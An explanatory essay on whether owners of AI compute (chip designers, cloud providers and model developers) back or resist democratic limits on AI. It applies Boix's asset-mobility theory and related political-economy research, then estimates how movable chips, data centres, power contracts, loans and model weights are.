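# Whether owners of AI compute support or resist democratic checks on AI power

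## The theory that mobile wealth fears democracy less

Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run AI models. A fairly small group of firms owns it or controls who gets it. Voters, legislatures and courts have started to limit what those firms may build, sell and do. Some of the firms have fought these limits, while others have backed them.

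According to a long-standing theory in political economy, owners of wealth fear democratic rule less when they can move their wealth out of voters' reach. A majority can tax landowners heavily because they cannot move their land, but it has to tax bankers less because they can send their money abroad. Whether the theory applies to owners of AI compute is an open question. The answer affects which firms a legislature can expect to support it when it tries to limit AI.

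The AI industry contains both kinds of wealth. Take a data centre on the edge of a town. The owner has poured concrete, run cables to a substation and signed contracts for power. If the county raises the tax on the site, the owner can pay, sue or campaign against the county's officials, but nobody is going to load the building onto a ship. Now take a crate of AI chips that the designer has not yet sold. It can go to a buyer in Ohio or a buyer in Norway, and if one place makes the sale costly the designer can look to the other. Going by the theory, officials should expect a fight from the owner of the building and a shrug from the owner of the crate. (A national government can of course forbid the crate to cross the border, and that complicates things a good deal.)

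### Who owns compute, and what counts as a check

A compute owner is a firm that owns AI chips or data centres, or controls their supply or use. Chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD sell most of their chips, but they count as compute owners because they have a large say in who gets new ones. Cloud providers rent out computing capacity from their data centres. The largest and most diversified, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Smaller providers that mainly rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, are called neoclouds. Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train the most advanced AI models, and count as compute owners if they own capacity or lease it long term.

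These categories overlap. Google designs chips, runs a cloud business and trains its own models. One company can own some assets that are very hard to move and others that it could move quickly, so its position on a law may depend on which part of the business the law affects.

A democratic check is a binding limit on how AI is made or used, set or enforced by voters, legislatures, courts or bodies answerable to them. A company's own safety policy does not count, because the company can rewrite it. Four kinds of check matter for compute owners, and the theory fits some much better than others.

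The theory best fits site-based rules: zoning permits, moratoriums on construction, property taxes and the exemptions from them. These rules apply because a data centre stands in the territory, so an owner who could move it could escape them.

A legislature might also impose safety duties on models, such as requiring developers to publish a safety plan, test a model for dangerous abilities or report serious incidents. Such a law can be site-based, covering firms located in the territory, or market-based, covering any model sold or used there, wherever it was trained. A developer cannot avoid a market-based law by moving its computers.

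Export controls require government permission to send listed goods or technology abroad. A new rule can therefore directly reduce the mobility of chips, since a chip that could go almost anywhere may need a licence once the rule takes effect.

Finally, a legislature or a court can limit the government's own use of AI, such as in surveillance or weapons. A supplier might lose a contract because of such a limit, or might welcome one that matches its own terms of use, and it is not obvious why its response should depend on how mobile its assets are.

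### Boix's model

The political scientist Carles Boix gave the theory its best-known formal statement in the book *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003). He had already worked out the main idea in *Democracy and inequality* (2001), which is that people choose between political regimes based on the taxes they expect under each.

In the model, some people own much more capital than others. The government taxes everyone at a single rate and divides the revenue equally, so anyone with less capital than average gains and anyone with more loses. Under universal suffrage, the tax rate is set by the median voter, the person in the middle of the distribution. A few very rich people pull the average up, so the median voter has less than the average and wants some redistribution.

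Waste is one of two things that stop the median voter from taking everything, since people work and invest less as the tax rises. A common simplification sets the waste at half the square of the tax rate, τ. Raising the rate slightly then brings the voter extra transfers in proportion to 1 − τ and extra tax in proportion to k_p, the voter's capital holding divided by the average holding. The voter stops raising the rate where the two are equal, at τ = 1 − k_p. A voter with 30 percent of the average holding would choose a rate of 0.7.

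The other limit is exit, and this is where mobility comes in. Asset specificity, written σ, is the share of an asset's value that the owner loses by moving it to another jurisdiction. It runs from 0 for something fully mobile to 1 for something fixed. Capital worth k at home is worth k(1 − σ) abroad. An owner who stays and pays the tax keeps k(1 − τ). Staying is better as long as τ is no higher than σ, so σ is the most that voters can charge before the capital leaves and they collect nothing. Putting the two limits together, the voter's chosen rate is

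τ* = min[1 − k_p, σ]

that is, whichever of the two numbers is smaller.

Owners expect this tax, and they can either accept democracy and pay it or try to keep the majority from governing. Repression has a cost, ρ, which includes soldiers, police and the risk of a revolt. Owners resist democracy when the tax would cost them more than ρ, and accept it otherwise.

An example with invented numbers shows how much σ matters. Three owners each hold capital of k = 100. The median voter has k_p = 0.3, and repression would cost each owner ρ = 40. The owners differ only in how easily their capital can move.

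| Specificity σ | Rate the voter wants, 1 − k_p | Rate the voter sets, τ* | Cost of the tax to the owner | Cost of repression ρ | Owner's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (fixed) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 70 | 40 | resists |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 50 | 40 | resists |
| 0.1 (nearly mobile) | 0.7 | 0.1 | 10 | 40 | accepts |

The switch comes at σ = 0.4, where the tax and the repression cost the same. The sums overstate the loss because they leave out the transfer each owner would get back when the government shares out the revenue, but the difference is small for an owner far richer than average.

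Greater equality, like mobility, can lower the tax that owners face under democracy. If the median voter had k_p = 0.7 instead of 0.3, the voter would want a rate of only 0.3, and even the owner of fixed capital would accept the resulting tax of 30. *Empirical Evidence* (Boix 2015), a chapter in the online edition of the 2003 book, names the distribution of income and the mobility of assets as the long-run determinants of a country's regime and tests them on data from 1850 to 1990.

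In the 2001 version, voters who care about future growth may also hold the tax below the rate that would benefit them most today. This makes democracy easier for owners to accept, but only if they believe the restraint will last. Boix thought that strong unions and parties helped to reassure owners, because they outlive individual voters and can discipline them. A firm deciding whether to sink money into a data centre has much the same worry about a tax exemption that the next county government could repeal.

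Owners may also disagree with each other about democracy. If commercial capital can move but land cannot, merchants expect a low tax under democracy and farmers expect a high one. Workers and merchants may then ally against the farmers, even though the merchants are the richest people in the country. If something similar happens with compute, some AI firms are likely to side with voters against other AI firms.

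An owner whose wealth can't be moved has a motive to resist democracy, but whether the owner succeeds also depends on each side's resources.

### What an owner's acceptance is worth

In the bottom row of the table, the voter wanted a tax rate of 0.7 and got 0.1. The owner accepts democracy because it can do very little to the owner. Whether that is good news depends on whether one cares more about the survival of elections or about what a majority can achieve by winning them. Boix noticed that mobile capital makes democracy more likely but also pushes taxes down to a level that many voters may find unsatisfactory.

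The economist Albert Hirschman had supplied the terms for this argument a generation earlier. People unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, applied these terms to governments and found that opinion about the exit of capital had almost reversed since the eighteenth century. Montesquieu had praised the bill of exchange, a written order to pay that let merchants send wealth across borders, because rulers could no longer simply seize a merchant's fortune. Adam Smith drew the same contrast as Boix, between land, which cannot be removed, and "stock", whose owner is "properly a citizen of the world". Both writers had kings in mind, but by the 1970s, as Hirschman saw it, capital was often fleeing governments that wanted to tax excessive privileges or spread the gains of growth more fairly, and the threat of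 flight could work as a veto on such reforms.

Owners' ability to leave can therefore restrain an arbitrary ruler, but it can also defeat an elected reformer. *Constraints on Democracy*, an essay in *Perspectives Journal*, treats control over the movement of capital between jurisdictions as a necessary condition for genuinely democratic policy-making. On that view, a government that relies on mobile owners to tolerate elections has given up much of the control over policy that elections are meant to give voters.

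This makes a compute owner's silence hard to interpret. If a chip designer raises no objection to a bill, it may regard the bill as legitimate, or the bill may affect only assets it could move. Legislators may also have softened the bill before publishing it because they worried that the designer would take its business elsewhere.

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (2017) models the last possibility as a game. A government has taken something worth 1 from a citizen, which could also be a firm. The firm can accept the loss, leave for an outside option worth E, or protest at a cost c. If the firm protests, the government either returns what it took or ignores the protest, in which case the firm can still leave. Keeping the firm is worth L to the government.

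Working backwards from the last move shows that the government gives way only if E is above 0 and L is above 1. The first condition means that the firm would rather leave than stay and lose, and the second means that the government values the firm's presence more than what it took. Even a firm that can leave without losing anything has no leverage over a government that would be just as happy to see it go.

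A longer version of the game starts with the government deciding whether to take anything from the firm. If the government depends on a mobile firm, it leaves the firm alone, and the firm never has to protest. The most powerful firms may therefore lobby least, and counting meetings with officials or campaign donations would miss their influence. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* illustrates the effect of mobility with the financial crisis of 2008, when the United States rescued its banks quickly but helped its carmakers slowly and reluctantly. The paper attributes this partly to finance having more credible ways of leaving.

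In a version of the game with taxes, the government depends on the firm for revenue. If it raises its rate from τ_L to τ_H, it collects the higher amount once, then loses the firm and all later revenue. Raising the rate is a mistake if the government values next year's revenue at a fraction δ of this year's, where δ is at least 1 − τ_L/τ_H. For example, doubling a hypothetical tax from 10 to 20 percent would be a mistake for any government that values next year's revenue at half of this year's or more. Officials who expect to lose the next election might value it at less than half.

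### Owners who cannot leave

Theorists also disagree about owners of fixed assets. In Boix's model these owners resist democracy because they have "a direct and strong interest in tutoring the state". Hirschman expected a milder response. He argued that owners of capital in the largest and most powerful countries feel they have nowhere else to go, so they turn to voice. They try to shape public opinion and policy, support an ideology that defends their position, and make concessions where reform is plainly needed. A data-centre company uses voice when it finances a campaign against a tax or offers to pay for its own power lines to keep its permit. In both cases it tries to influence the decision but leaves the voters' right to decide intact.

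Hirschman's point about large countries complicates the theory. Even an asset that could physically move is effectively stuck if no other country offers a comparable market, suppliers and protection for property. An American firm's σ therefore depends on what other countries offer, as well as on how hard its equipment is to move.

Scholars disagree about whether voice works without exit. In the 2017 game, a government ignores a firm that it knows cannot leave, and the firm, expecting this, does not protest. The paper therefore criticizes the common claim that actors without a credible exit lobby most. In its model, the immobile capitalists Hirschman describes would waste their money by lobbying.

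If the government cannot tell which firms are able to leave, firms that cannot leave may still threaten to, and they sometimes get what they want. This uncertainty narrows the gap between mobile and fixed owners. It also gives fixed owners a strong reason to hide that they cannot move, so a compute owner's public threat to relocate is weak evidence that the owner could do it.

The bigger reason is probably that hardly any large firm is completely immobile. A company cannot move the data centre it has already built in the county, but it may be planning three more, which it can build anywhere. Charles Lindblom, a Yale political scientist, based a theory of business power on decisions of this kind. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* describes Lindblom's book *Politics and Markets* (1977) and what Lindblom called the privileged position of business. In Lindblom's account, companies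 decide where to build, which technology to use and how to organise the work. Voters do not control these decisions, but jobs and growth depend on them, and no government can ignore jobs and growth. Business therefore has more influence on policy than any other interest group.

Lindblom returned to the argument in a 1982 article, "The Market as Prison". As Farrelly (2007) summarises it in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, many reforms of the market automatically set off a punishment in the form of unemployment or a sluggish economy. This can happen without managers conspiring or even talking to each other, because the government feels the effect when enough of them respond to a new rule by postponing an investment. Unlike exit in Boix's model, this doesn't require capital to cross a border, since a company can leave its money in the bank.

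Blokland's example is Tesla's car factory in Brandenburg, the mostly rural German state around Berlin. The plant took an estimated €5 billion to build, in a state whose economy produced about €74 billion a year, and other German states wanted it. Elon Musk and the state government reached their agreement in November 2019, before a factory existed to tax or regulate. The work that followed included changing zoning plans, clearing 300 hectares of forest, building access roads and moving a railway station two kilometres. Tesla's privileged position still had limits. Environmental reviews and objections from residents and civil society groups delayed the final permits, and the factory missed its planned production start in July 2021 and opened in March 2022.

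A company can take its money elsewhere until the money is spent on a data centre, which is hard to move or put to another use. The company's bargaining power with the government is therefore greatest before construction and weaker afterwards, unless the government wants it to build another.

### From taxes and regimes to particular rules

Boix's model is about taxes and whole political systems, while disputes over AI are mostly about individual rules inside working democracies, so the model fits them imperfectly in several ways.

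First, resistance costs far less for a company that dislikes a bill than for Boix's owners, who have to pay for repression. The company needs only lawyers, lobbyists and perhaps a campaign fund. If ρ in the worked example were 5 instead of 40, the owner with σ = 0.1 would resist too, because the tax of 10 would cost more than resisting. Owners of mobile wealth may therefore oppose even rules that hardly hurt them. The theory can still predict that they will resist less strongly than owners of fixed wealth, but it no longer cleanly separates those who accept from those who resist. Second, a company can oppose a bill without opposing democracy. If it argues its case before a legislature and then obeys the law, it has accepted the check, even if it hated the bill. Trying to take the decision away from voters or their representatives is closer to the resistance Boix had in mind.

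Rules are also harder to adjust gradually than taxes. Voters can lower a tax rate until the owner just prefers to stay, but there is no obvious way to do that with a ban. Legislators can instead add exemptions, raise thresholds, delay starting dates or reduce penalties. These changes are the closest equivalent in AI law to the drop from 0.7 to 0.1 in the table. When a firm moves from opposing a bill to supporting it, the first thing to check is how the text changed in between.

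In the model, voters want revenue, so they always lose when capital leaves. But residents who object to a data centre's noise or electricity demand may be glad to see it go elsewhere. In the terms of *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, L is low, and threatening to leave gives the owner little influence. A state government counting on tax receipts from the same project may want it to stay, so the threat can sway the state even when it doesn't sway the town.

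Market-based rules need a different measure of mobility. A developer can escape such a rule only by giving up its customers in the territory the rule covers, so its mobility depends on the value of that market and hardly at all on the location of its chips. The developer can still exit in the broad sense of the 2017 model, which includes any withdrawal of custom or assets, by withholding a product. But a firm with perfectly mobile computers may be unable to afford the lost sales.

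Export controls give owners of more mobile assets more reason to resist, the opposite of what the theory predicts. A chip designer values its ability to sell across borders, and an export control takes that ability away. If the owners of the most mobile assets prove to be the strongest opponents of export controls, that would contradict the claim that mobile wealth fears democracy less. It would still fit the reasoning behind the claim, which is that owners weigh what they would lose under a measure against what they would lose by fighting it.

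### Other reasons to back or fight a check

AI firms compete with each other for customers, unlike the capital owners in Boix's theory, who differ in what they own. A firm may therefore support a rule because it hurts competitors more than itself, which economists call raising rivals' costs. Suppose, for illustration, that a safety law required every developer to spend $10 million a year on testing. A company with revenue in the billions would barely notice the expense, but a start-up might have to close. If this motive explains how compute owners behave, they should back rules that win them market share and change sides when an amendment shifts the burden onto them, even if their assets stay where they are.

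A firm may also go along with the current government's preferences because it needs something from that government. Governments buy computing services, grant permits and export licences, and decide whom to investigate. This explanation emphasizes business's dependence on government, whereas Lindblom stressed how much governments depend on business. If this explanation is right, firms with the most at stake in contracts or licences will stay close to the people in office and adjust when new people take over. The firms best placed to insist on checks on the government's own use of AI will also have the strongest reasons to keep quiet.

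The remaining possibility is that the people who run these companies mean what they say. Some founders hold strong views about the dangers of AI, and others about the dangers of regulation. A founder with firm control of a company can act on such views at the shareholders' expense. Statements of principle prove little by themselves because they are easy to make. Better evidence would be a position that cost the company money, or one that its leaders took before they had a commercial reason to. If conviction matters, firms with similar assets and markets should also take different positions, which neither mobility nor rivalry would explain.

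More than one of these explanations can hold for the same firm, and a single episode will rarely show which ones do. Comparing cases is more informative. If two companies with similar buildings, chips and customers take opposite sides on a bill, mobility cannot explain the difference. Mobility becomes hard to dismiss if a company accepts a check on the assets it can move but fights a check on those it cannot, while its rivals, leaders and dealings with the government stay the same.

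## Landowners, industrialists and investors as earlier tests

For decades, political scientists have compared how landowners, industrialists and shareholders respond to democracy. Owners of large estates often fought it. It is much less certain that they fought it because land cannot move, and that explanation is the part of the theory that matters for compute.

### Boix's evidence

Boix tested the model on two datasets that follow many countries year by year, one from 1950 to 1990 and the other from 1850 to 1980. He used them to estimate how likely a dictatorship was to become democratic and how likely a democracy was to break down.

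There are no official statistics on how mobile a country's wealth is, so Boix used agriculture's share of the economy as a stand-in for asset specificity, or how hard wealth is to move. Hugh-Jones (2010) reports in *Interstate Competition and Political Stability* that democracies with more specific assets were more likely to break down, but dictatorships with more specific assets were no less likely to democratise. Only the first result fits the theory. If owners of fixed wealth fear majority rule, dictatorships with more of that wealth should also be less likely to democratise. Hugh-Jones also doubts that agriculture affects politics only through specificity. Farming countries differ from industrial ones in other ways, including how much their richest people depend on cheap labour.

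Boix measured the distribution of land by the percentage of holdings that were family farms, a measure that ignores the size of the farms. Albertus (2017), in *Landowners and democracy*, gives the example of Brazil around 1980, where 37 percent of holdings were smaller than five hectares but together covered only 1.3 percent of the land.

To find out what owners wanted, Boix studied the history of the Swiss cantons and the American states. *Historical Evidence* (2015), the online edition of that chapter, explains that he chose them because both countries were loose federations for long periods, so neighbouring territories could have very different voting rules, and because both largely avoided the wars and revolutions that changed regimes elsewhere. In *Democracy and redistribution*, Boix contrasts the early success of democracy in agrarian Norway, Switzerland and the north-eastern United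 States with its failure in countries that had a powerful landowning class. Within Switzerland, herders in Alpine cantons such as Uri governed themselves through open-air assemblies, while a few patrician families ruled Bern.

These contrasts support the part of the model about equality. The herders could accept majority rule because few of them owned much more than their neighbours. The contrasts are weak evidence about mobility, because neither a pasture in Uri nor a plantation in Georgia can be moved.

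Later Swiss votes suggest that landowners could also influence how other people voted. Four times between 1866 and 1877, the roughly 80 percent of adult male citizens who could vote decided whether to extend the suffrage to the other 20 percent. Narrow majorities refused every time, and opposition was strongest where land ownership was most unequal. *Landholding inequality, social control and mass opposition to suffrage extension* attributes this to local elites, who had a motive to oppose the extension and the means to get other people to vote the same way.

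### Land, capital and the hump

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offered a rival model in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), in which the rich face a threat of revolution. The rich can promise the poor a larger share, but the poor know the promise may lapse once the threat passes. Extending the vote makes the promise credible, because the poor can then set taxes themselves. The rich can instead use repression.

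Acemoglu and Robinson concluded that elites who own capital accept democracy more readily than elites who own land, for two reasons besides the ease of moving capital abroad. First, voters have reason to tax capital less heavily than land, because taxing capital discourages investment, while land is still there after it is taxed. Second, repression damages factories and commerce more than fields. Industrialists therefore expect to lose less under democracy than landowners do, and to lose more by preventing it. Acemoglu and Robinson derived this from their model and illustrated it with national histories, so it has less statistical backing than Boix's claims.

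Acemoglu and Robinson also disagreed with Boix about inequality. Boix expected democratisation to become steadily less likely as inequality rises, whereas they expected it to be most likely at middling levels of inequality. Suppose repression costs the rich 40. If democracy would take only 5 from them, the poor have too little to gain to threaten a revolution, and nothing changes. If it would take 30, the poor press for it and the rich give way. If it would take 60, the poor press harder still, but the rich pay for repression instead. Both models predict that inequality makes an existing democracy more fragile.

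There is little statistical evidence for either a straight-line or a hump-shaped relationship between inequality and regime change. To test for both, Albertus added inequality and its square to a model of regime changes between 1955 and 2005, and neither term came close to statistical significance.

### When owners can invest abroad

The shape may depend on whether rich people can move their money abroad. Freeman and Quinn tested this in *The Economic Origins of Democracy Reconsidered* (2012), using a panel of countries after the Second World War. They separated autocracies by financial openness, meaning how freely residents can buy foreign assets and foreigners can buy domestic ones. Quinn had earlier built a measure of this openness from the International Monetary Fund's annual reports on exchange restrictions.

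Freeman and Quinn found that financially closed autocracies were most likely to become democratic when inequality was at a middling level. Among financially open autocracies, the more unequal the country, the more likely it was to become democratic.

Boix's limit on the tax rate cannot by itself explain the positive relationship between inequality and democracy. When capital can leave easily, the threat of exit determines the tax rate, so inequality would have no effect. For democracy to increase with inequality, demand for it must grow as inequality rises while the elite's resistance stays low.

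Freeman and Quinn explain the low resistance by diversification, which leaves owners with less at stake in a single country. In the worked example of Boix's model, the owner of fixed capital faced a tax of 70 and preferred to pay 40 for repression. If that capital is an estate, and the owner sells half of it to foreigners and buys shares abroad, the same tax costs the owner only 35. Repression at 40 is then no longer worth it, even though the land has not moved.

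Diversification also makes it harder for the elite to act together. Families who all own estates in the same valley have the same enemies and can agree to pay for the same militia. Once they spread their money across several countries and foreigners own part of the valley, they have less in common.

The main weakness is that governments choose whether to open their financial systems. A dictatorship that lets its citizens invest abroad may already be relaxing its control in other ways, and those changes, rather than the foreign investment, could lead to democracy.

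Share prices measure investors' fears more directly. Marginal Revolution's *Who values democracy?* (2026) describes a *Journal of Political Economy* paper by Max Miller covering 90 countries over 200 years. Before and during democratisations, investors demanded a much higher risk premium, the extra return for holding a risky asset, which pushed share prices down. The increase in the premium was about as large as in a financial crisis. Miller used a shift in Catholic doctrine in favour of democracy to show that democratisation caused the increase. Moves towards autocracy had a negligible effect on prices.

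This is compatible with the theory even though shares are among the easiest assets to sell, because the theory depends on whether the factory itself can be moved, and selling a share doesn't move it. The buyer will face the new taxes and so pays less for the share, which means whoever owns it when the news breaks bears the loss.

Miller's investors were right to worry, since successful democratisations enlarged the public sector, reduced income inequality and raised labour's share of income. Lower inequality and higher taxes explain only about half of the effect on prices, and greater economic competition and more equal government spending explain the rest. Established companies can therefore lose from democracy even if their taxes don't rise.

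### Landowners who backed democracy

Landowners in Britain eventually supported democracy, and powerful landed elites in Colombia, Pakistan, Thailand and Venezuela did so more recently. To find out how common this was, Albertus measured the share of a country's families who worked in agriculture without owning land or having similar rights to it. A high share implies a powerful class of landowners who depend on cheap labour. The share ranges from 0.1 percent in the United States in the early 2000s to 73.2 percent in Iraq in the early 1950s.

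Before 1974, democracies with more of this kind of agriculture were more likely to break down, as the older literature predicted. After 1974, Albertus detected no such effect. Dictatorships with more of it were somewhat more likely to become democratic in that period, although that result is significant only at the 10 percent level.

Freeman and Quinn's mechanism could explain the change if landowners had bought foreign assets and stopped worrying about democracy. Albertus tested it against two other explanations. One was that dictators had been confiscating estates in many countries, so landowners may have wanted a government with limited power. The other was that rural insurgencies had made repression harder. Albertus found that financial openness made no detectable difference to how landowners' strength affected whether democracy arose or survived. Financial openness also spread mostly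 from the 1990s, after the change had begun.

The evidence for fear is better, though uneven. During civil conflict, landowner-dominated agriculture was associated with more transitions to democracy and no longer made democracies shorter-lived. When nearby countries were redistributing land, landowner dominance did less harm to existing democracies, but the estimate for new democracies is too imprecise to show much. The estimate for financial openness is also imprecise, so a moderate effect remains possible. Industrialists may also have diversified abroad while landlords did not, in which case Freeman and Quinn could be right about elites in general.

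Albertus had another way to tell the explanations apart. Landowners who could escape a democracy's taxes would have little reason to care how it worked, whereas landowners who feared it would want protection written into its rules. He compared democracies that differed by two standard deviations in labour-dependent agriculture. The democracy with more of it was 22 percent more likely to operate under a constitution written by a dictatorship, and 51 percent less likely to let local voters directly elect both their executive and their legislature. The statistics do not prove that landowners designed these rules, but some histories suggest they did. In Colombia's 1958 transition, landowners accepted national elections but helped to centralise the administration and deprive municipalities of an electoral voice.

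In *Inequality and Democratization* (2014), the political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels base their theory mainly on fear of the state. New elites, such as merchants and manufacturers, grow rich under a government that an older elite controls, and they have no say over the officials who could seize their property. They worry more about the ruler than about the poor, so they want elections and a parliament for protection.

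Ansell and Samuels therefore see land inequality as bad for democracy, because it usually means that an old elite is firmly in charge. Income inequality can be good for democracy, since it may mean that a new elite is rising. In a financially open autocracy, inequality could reflect a growing class of business owners who want to restrain the government, which is another possible explanation for Freeman and Quinn's upward slope.

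### Competition between states

In Boix's account, owners worry about voters. Hugh-Jones built a model in which everyone worries about the ruler, and mobility makes democracy less important to both owners and voters.

Suppose citizens' assets yield 100 at home, partly because the ruler has paid for roads and courts. Abroad, after foreign taxes and the cost of moving, the same assets would yield 40. A selfish ruler can take up to 60 before people leave. If moving becomes easier and the foreign yield rises to 90, the ruler can take only 10. An election that replaces this ruler with an honest one is worth up to 60 to citizens in the first case and 10 in the second.

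Elections also have a cost in the model, because a ruler who expects to lose office invests less in projects that pay off later. Mobility reduces the benefit of elections without reducing that cost, so citizens want democracy less. The ruler has less to lose from granting it, too. Hugh-Jones therefore predicts fewer changes of regime in either direction. (If competition becomes too strong, a bad ruler may give up on investment and simply plunder. He suggests Zimbabwe as a possible case.)

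To test this, Hugh-Jones used the financial openness of countries within 1,000 miles, since a country's politics may shape its own rules. He left out the rich democracies of the OECD. His estimates for 2000 imply that if neighbours had been one standard deviation more open, democracies would have been about a third as likely to change regime and dictatorships about three-quarters as likely. The result for dictatorships is not statistically significant when he compares each country only with itself over time.

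In both Boix's data and Hugh-Jones's, mobile wealth is associated with lasting democracies, but neither dataset shows that it helps to create new ones. Freeman and Quinn are more optimistic about new democracies, but they rely on each country's own openness. The evidence on whether democracies last is more reliable, and it is also the relevant evidence for AI law, since most disputes over AI law take place in established democracies.

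Hugh-Jones's model also suggests that owners who fear democracy less may simply be indifferent to it. He quotes Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's long-serving leader, imagining a young citizen who would rather keep a house in Perth or Vancouver than spend a lifetime trying to change Singapore. An owner like that will neither pay soldiers to stop an election nor do much to defend one.

### From a landed class to a few large firms

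Freeman and Quinn's point about stakes applies fairly directly to compute. A cloud provider with data centres in twenty countries has less at stake in one country's laws than a provider whose sites are all in Texas. Their point about organisation applies less well. Thousands of families may lose the ability to act together when their investments are spread across many places, but a handful of AI companies can coordinate easily, and the largest can pay for a political campaign alone. A compute owner may therefore be a formidable opponent even in a place where it has little at stake.

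Landowners were hostile to majority rule partly because they feared losing cheap labour and control over their workers' votes. A data centre employs few people once it is running and has no tenants whose votes its owner could control. Its owner may therefore be less hostile to majority rule than a landowner was, even though the building is as immobile as an estate.

Fear of arbitrary government applies more readily to AI companies. A company that thinks officials might seize its technology or cut off its sales has the same reason as Ansell and Samuels's merchants to want courts and legislatures that can restrain those officials. Like Albertus's landowners, it may also care about who gets to decide, and accept a national law while trying to take power away from states or towns. Foreign governments can also affect the outcome. Boix's later article *Democracy, development and the international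 system* argues that the support great powers give to particular domestic groups affects whether a democracy survives.

Miller's finding about competition is historical evidence that rivalry, too, can give owners something to fear from democracy.

The historical estimates are also averages. Albertus's main models use about 2,300 to 3,200 observations, each covering one country in one year, so any one landowner's peculiarities hardly affect them. But only a few firms control most advanced compute, so one founder's convictions or one government contract could hide the effect of mobility or be mistaken for it.

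## Which parts of the AI industry can move

Boix had to use farming's share of the economy as a rough measure of how hard a country's wealth was to move. With compute, one can examine the assets directly, because there are only a few kinds and some have market prices. A data centre contains assets with very different values of σ, and different companies may own different parts.

### Chips before and after installation

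An unsold AI chip belongs to its designer, and apart from software it is about the most mobile thing in the industry. One of Nvidia's B200 chips costs $30,000 to $40,000 (Tan and Thelen 2025, *Cloud Capitalism and the AI Transition*), so freight is a trivial part of the price. AI equipment also costs about the same everywhere (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026, *The Compute Coalition*). A designer therefore gives up little by selling its chips in a different country, as long as export law allows it and demand there is strong. But it can't put off selling them, because older chips earn less as newer ones arrive, and Nvidia announced in 2024 that it would bring out new chips every year instead of every two years.

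Once AI chips are installed, their owner is often a cloud provider, but it can also be a company that exists only to own chips. xAI, Elon Musk's AI firm, arranged to lease the chips for its Colossus 2 data centre from such a company, which sought to raise about $20 billion to buy them.

Moving installed chips is expensive. Data Gravity's *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026), a newsletter article on a venture investor's website, gives rough resale values for equipment two or three years old. A buyer who takes over a running cluster might pay 50 to 70 percent of the price of new equipment. If the owner has to pull the machines out, recertify them and sell them in parts, a distressed sale might bring 30 to 50 percent. At the midpoints, the chips are worth 60 percent of the new price in place and 40 percent elsewhere, so σ is about a third. Across the full ranges, σ could be anywhere from 0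 to 0.57. The estimate leaves out the cost of fitting racks into a building designed for other racks, though an owner who isn't in distress could presumably wait for a better price.

These numbers are based on very little data. The broadest public record of used-chip sales that Data Gravity found covers 10,911 units sold over three years for $26.3 million, or about $2,400 each. At that price, few of them can have been recent top models.

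Owners also disagree on how fast the chips age. CoreWeave spreads the cost of its chips over six years, while its competitor Nebius uses four, and some investors who bet against the industry say two or three. The hourly rent for a chip fell from about $8 in early 2024 to $1.70 in October 2025, then recovered to about $2.35 by March 2026. Moving the chips also uses up part of their short working life. At the prices Phillips-Robins and colleagues use, a data centre drawing 100 megawatts takes in nearly $200 million a month when new and fully running, so three months of dismantling, shipping and reassembly would cost it nearly $600 million in sales.

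### Buildings and power

Cloud providers used to lease many of their buildings from property companies, but they increasingly build and own them. Nobody can move a building, so its σ is close to 1, and it loses value slowly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues spread the cost of buildings, power equipment and cooling over 15 years, and the cost of chips over four. David Nellor, writing for the Lowy Institute, likewise distinguishes physical life from economic life: a chip that still works may be uncompetitive within a few years, while the building around it remains useful.

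A data centre's grid connection may be worth more than its building. A new data centre can wait up to seven years for a connection in Northern Virginia or Germany, and up to ten in the Netherlands. An owner who leaves gives up its connection and has to queue for another one elsewhere.

Power contracts also tie an operator to a region. Microsoft, for example, has put money into restarting a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to supply its data centres. Gas turbines at a data centre, such as the roughly 460 megawatts xAI uses in Tennessee, are a partial exception. GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, has sold out through 2028, so an operator should be able to sell its used turbines.

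These figures give a very rough σ for a whole data centre. Bank of America's researchers estimate that computing equipment makes up about 80 percent of the cost. Suppose a new centre is worth 100, with 80 in equipment and 20 in everything else. If the equipment loses a third of its value in a move and everything else loses all of it, the owner loses about 47, so σ is 0.47. Four years later, the equipment may be worth nothing, and the building and power systems about 15. The owner would lose all of that 15 by moving, but is about to decide where to put the next 80 of equipment.

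### Loans against chips

A chip that could physically be moved may have to stay where it is for financial reasons. CoreWeave borrowed $8.5 billion in March 2026, and Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reports that it secured the loan with chips and contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion. The contracts seem to matter more to lenders than the chips. According to Data Gravity, CoreWeave pays 2.25 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate when its customer is a hyperscaler and 4.5 to 5.5 points above it on other contracts, for much the same hardware.

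The banks, funds and insurers that own this debt can sell it, subject to the terms of the loan, but the borrower has less freedom. Under CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) for a $3.1 billion loan, a separate subsidiary borrows the money and owes a premium if it repays early. The premium is a "make-whole" sum in the first year, 2 percent of the amount repaid in the second and 1 percent in the third. An amendment to another CoreWeave loan has special terms for subsidiaries in Spain, Britain and Sweden and for servers in Sweden, which suggests that lenders keep track of where their collateral is.

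These debts leave a neocloud little room for interruptions. CoreWeave owed $25.15 billion at the end of March 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026), and its net interest expense that quarter was $536 million, about 26% of its $2.08 billion revenue. Its August loan runs for about five years, but the customer contracts behind it average about three, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026). CoreWeave will have to renew those contracts or find new customers before it has repaid the loan, and a local rule that restricted the site in the fourth year could make that harder.

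### Model weights and staff

Model weights are the numbers a developer produces by training a model, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. The developer owns the weights and can copy them to another country at almost no cost. On their own, they have a σ of about 0. They quickly become outdated. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that a model running in a local data centre falls behind unless its provider keeps updating it, so whoever moves the weights also needs continued access to the researchers who improve them and the compute to train their successors.

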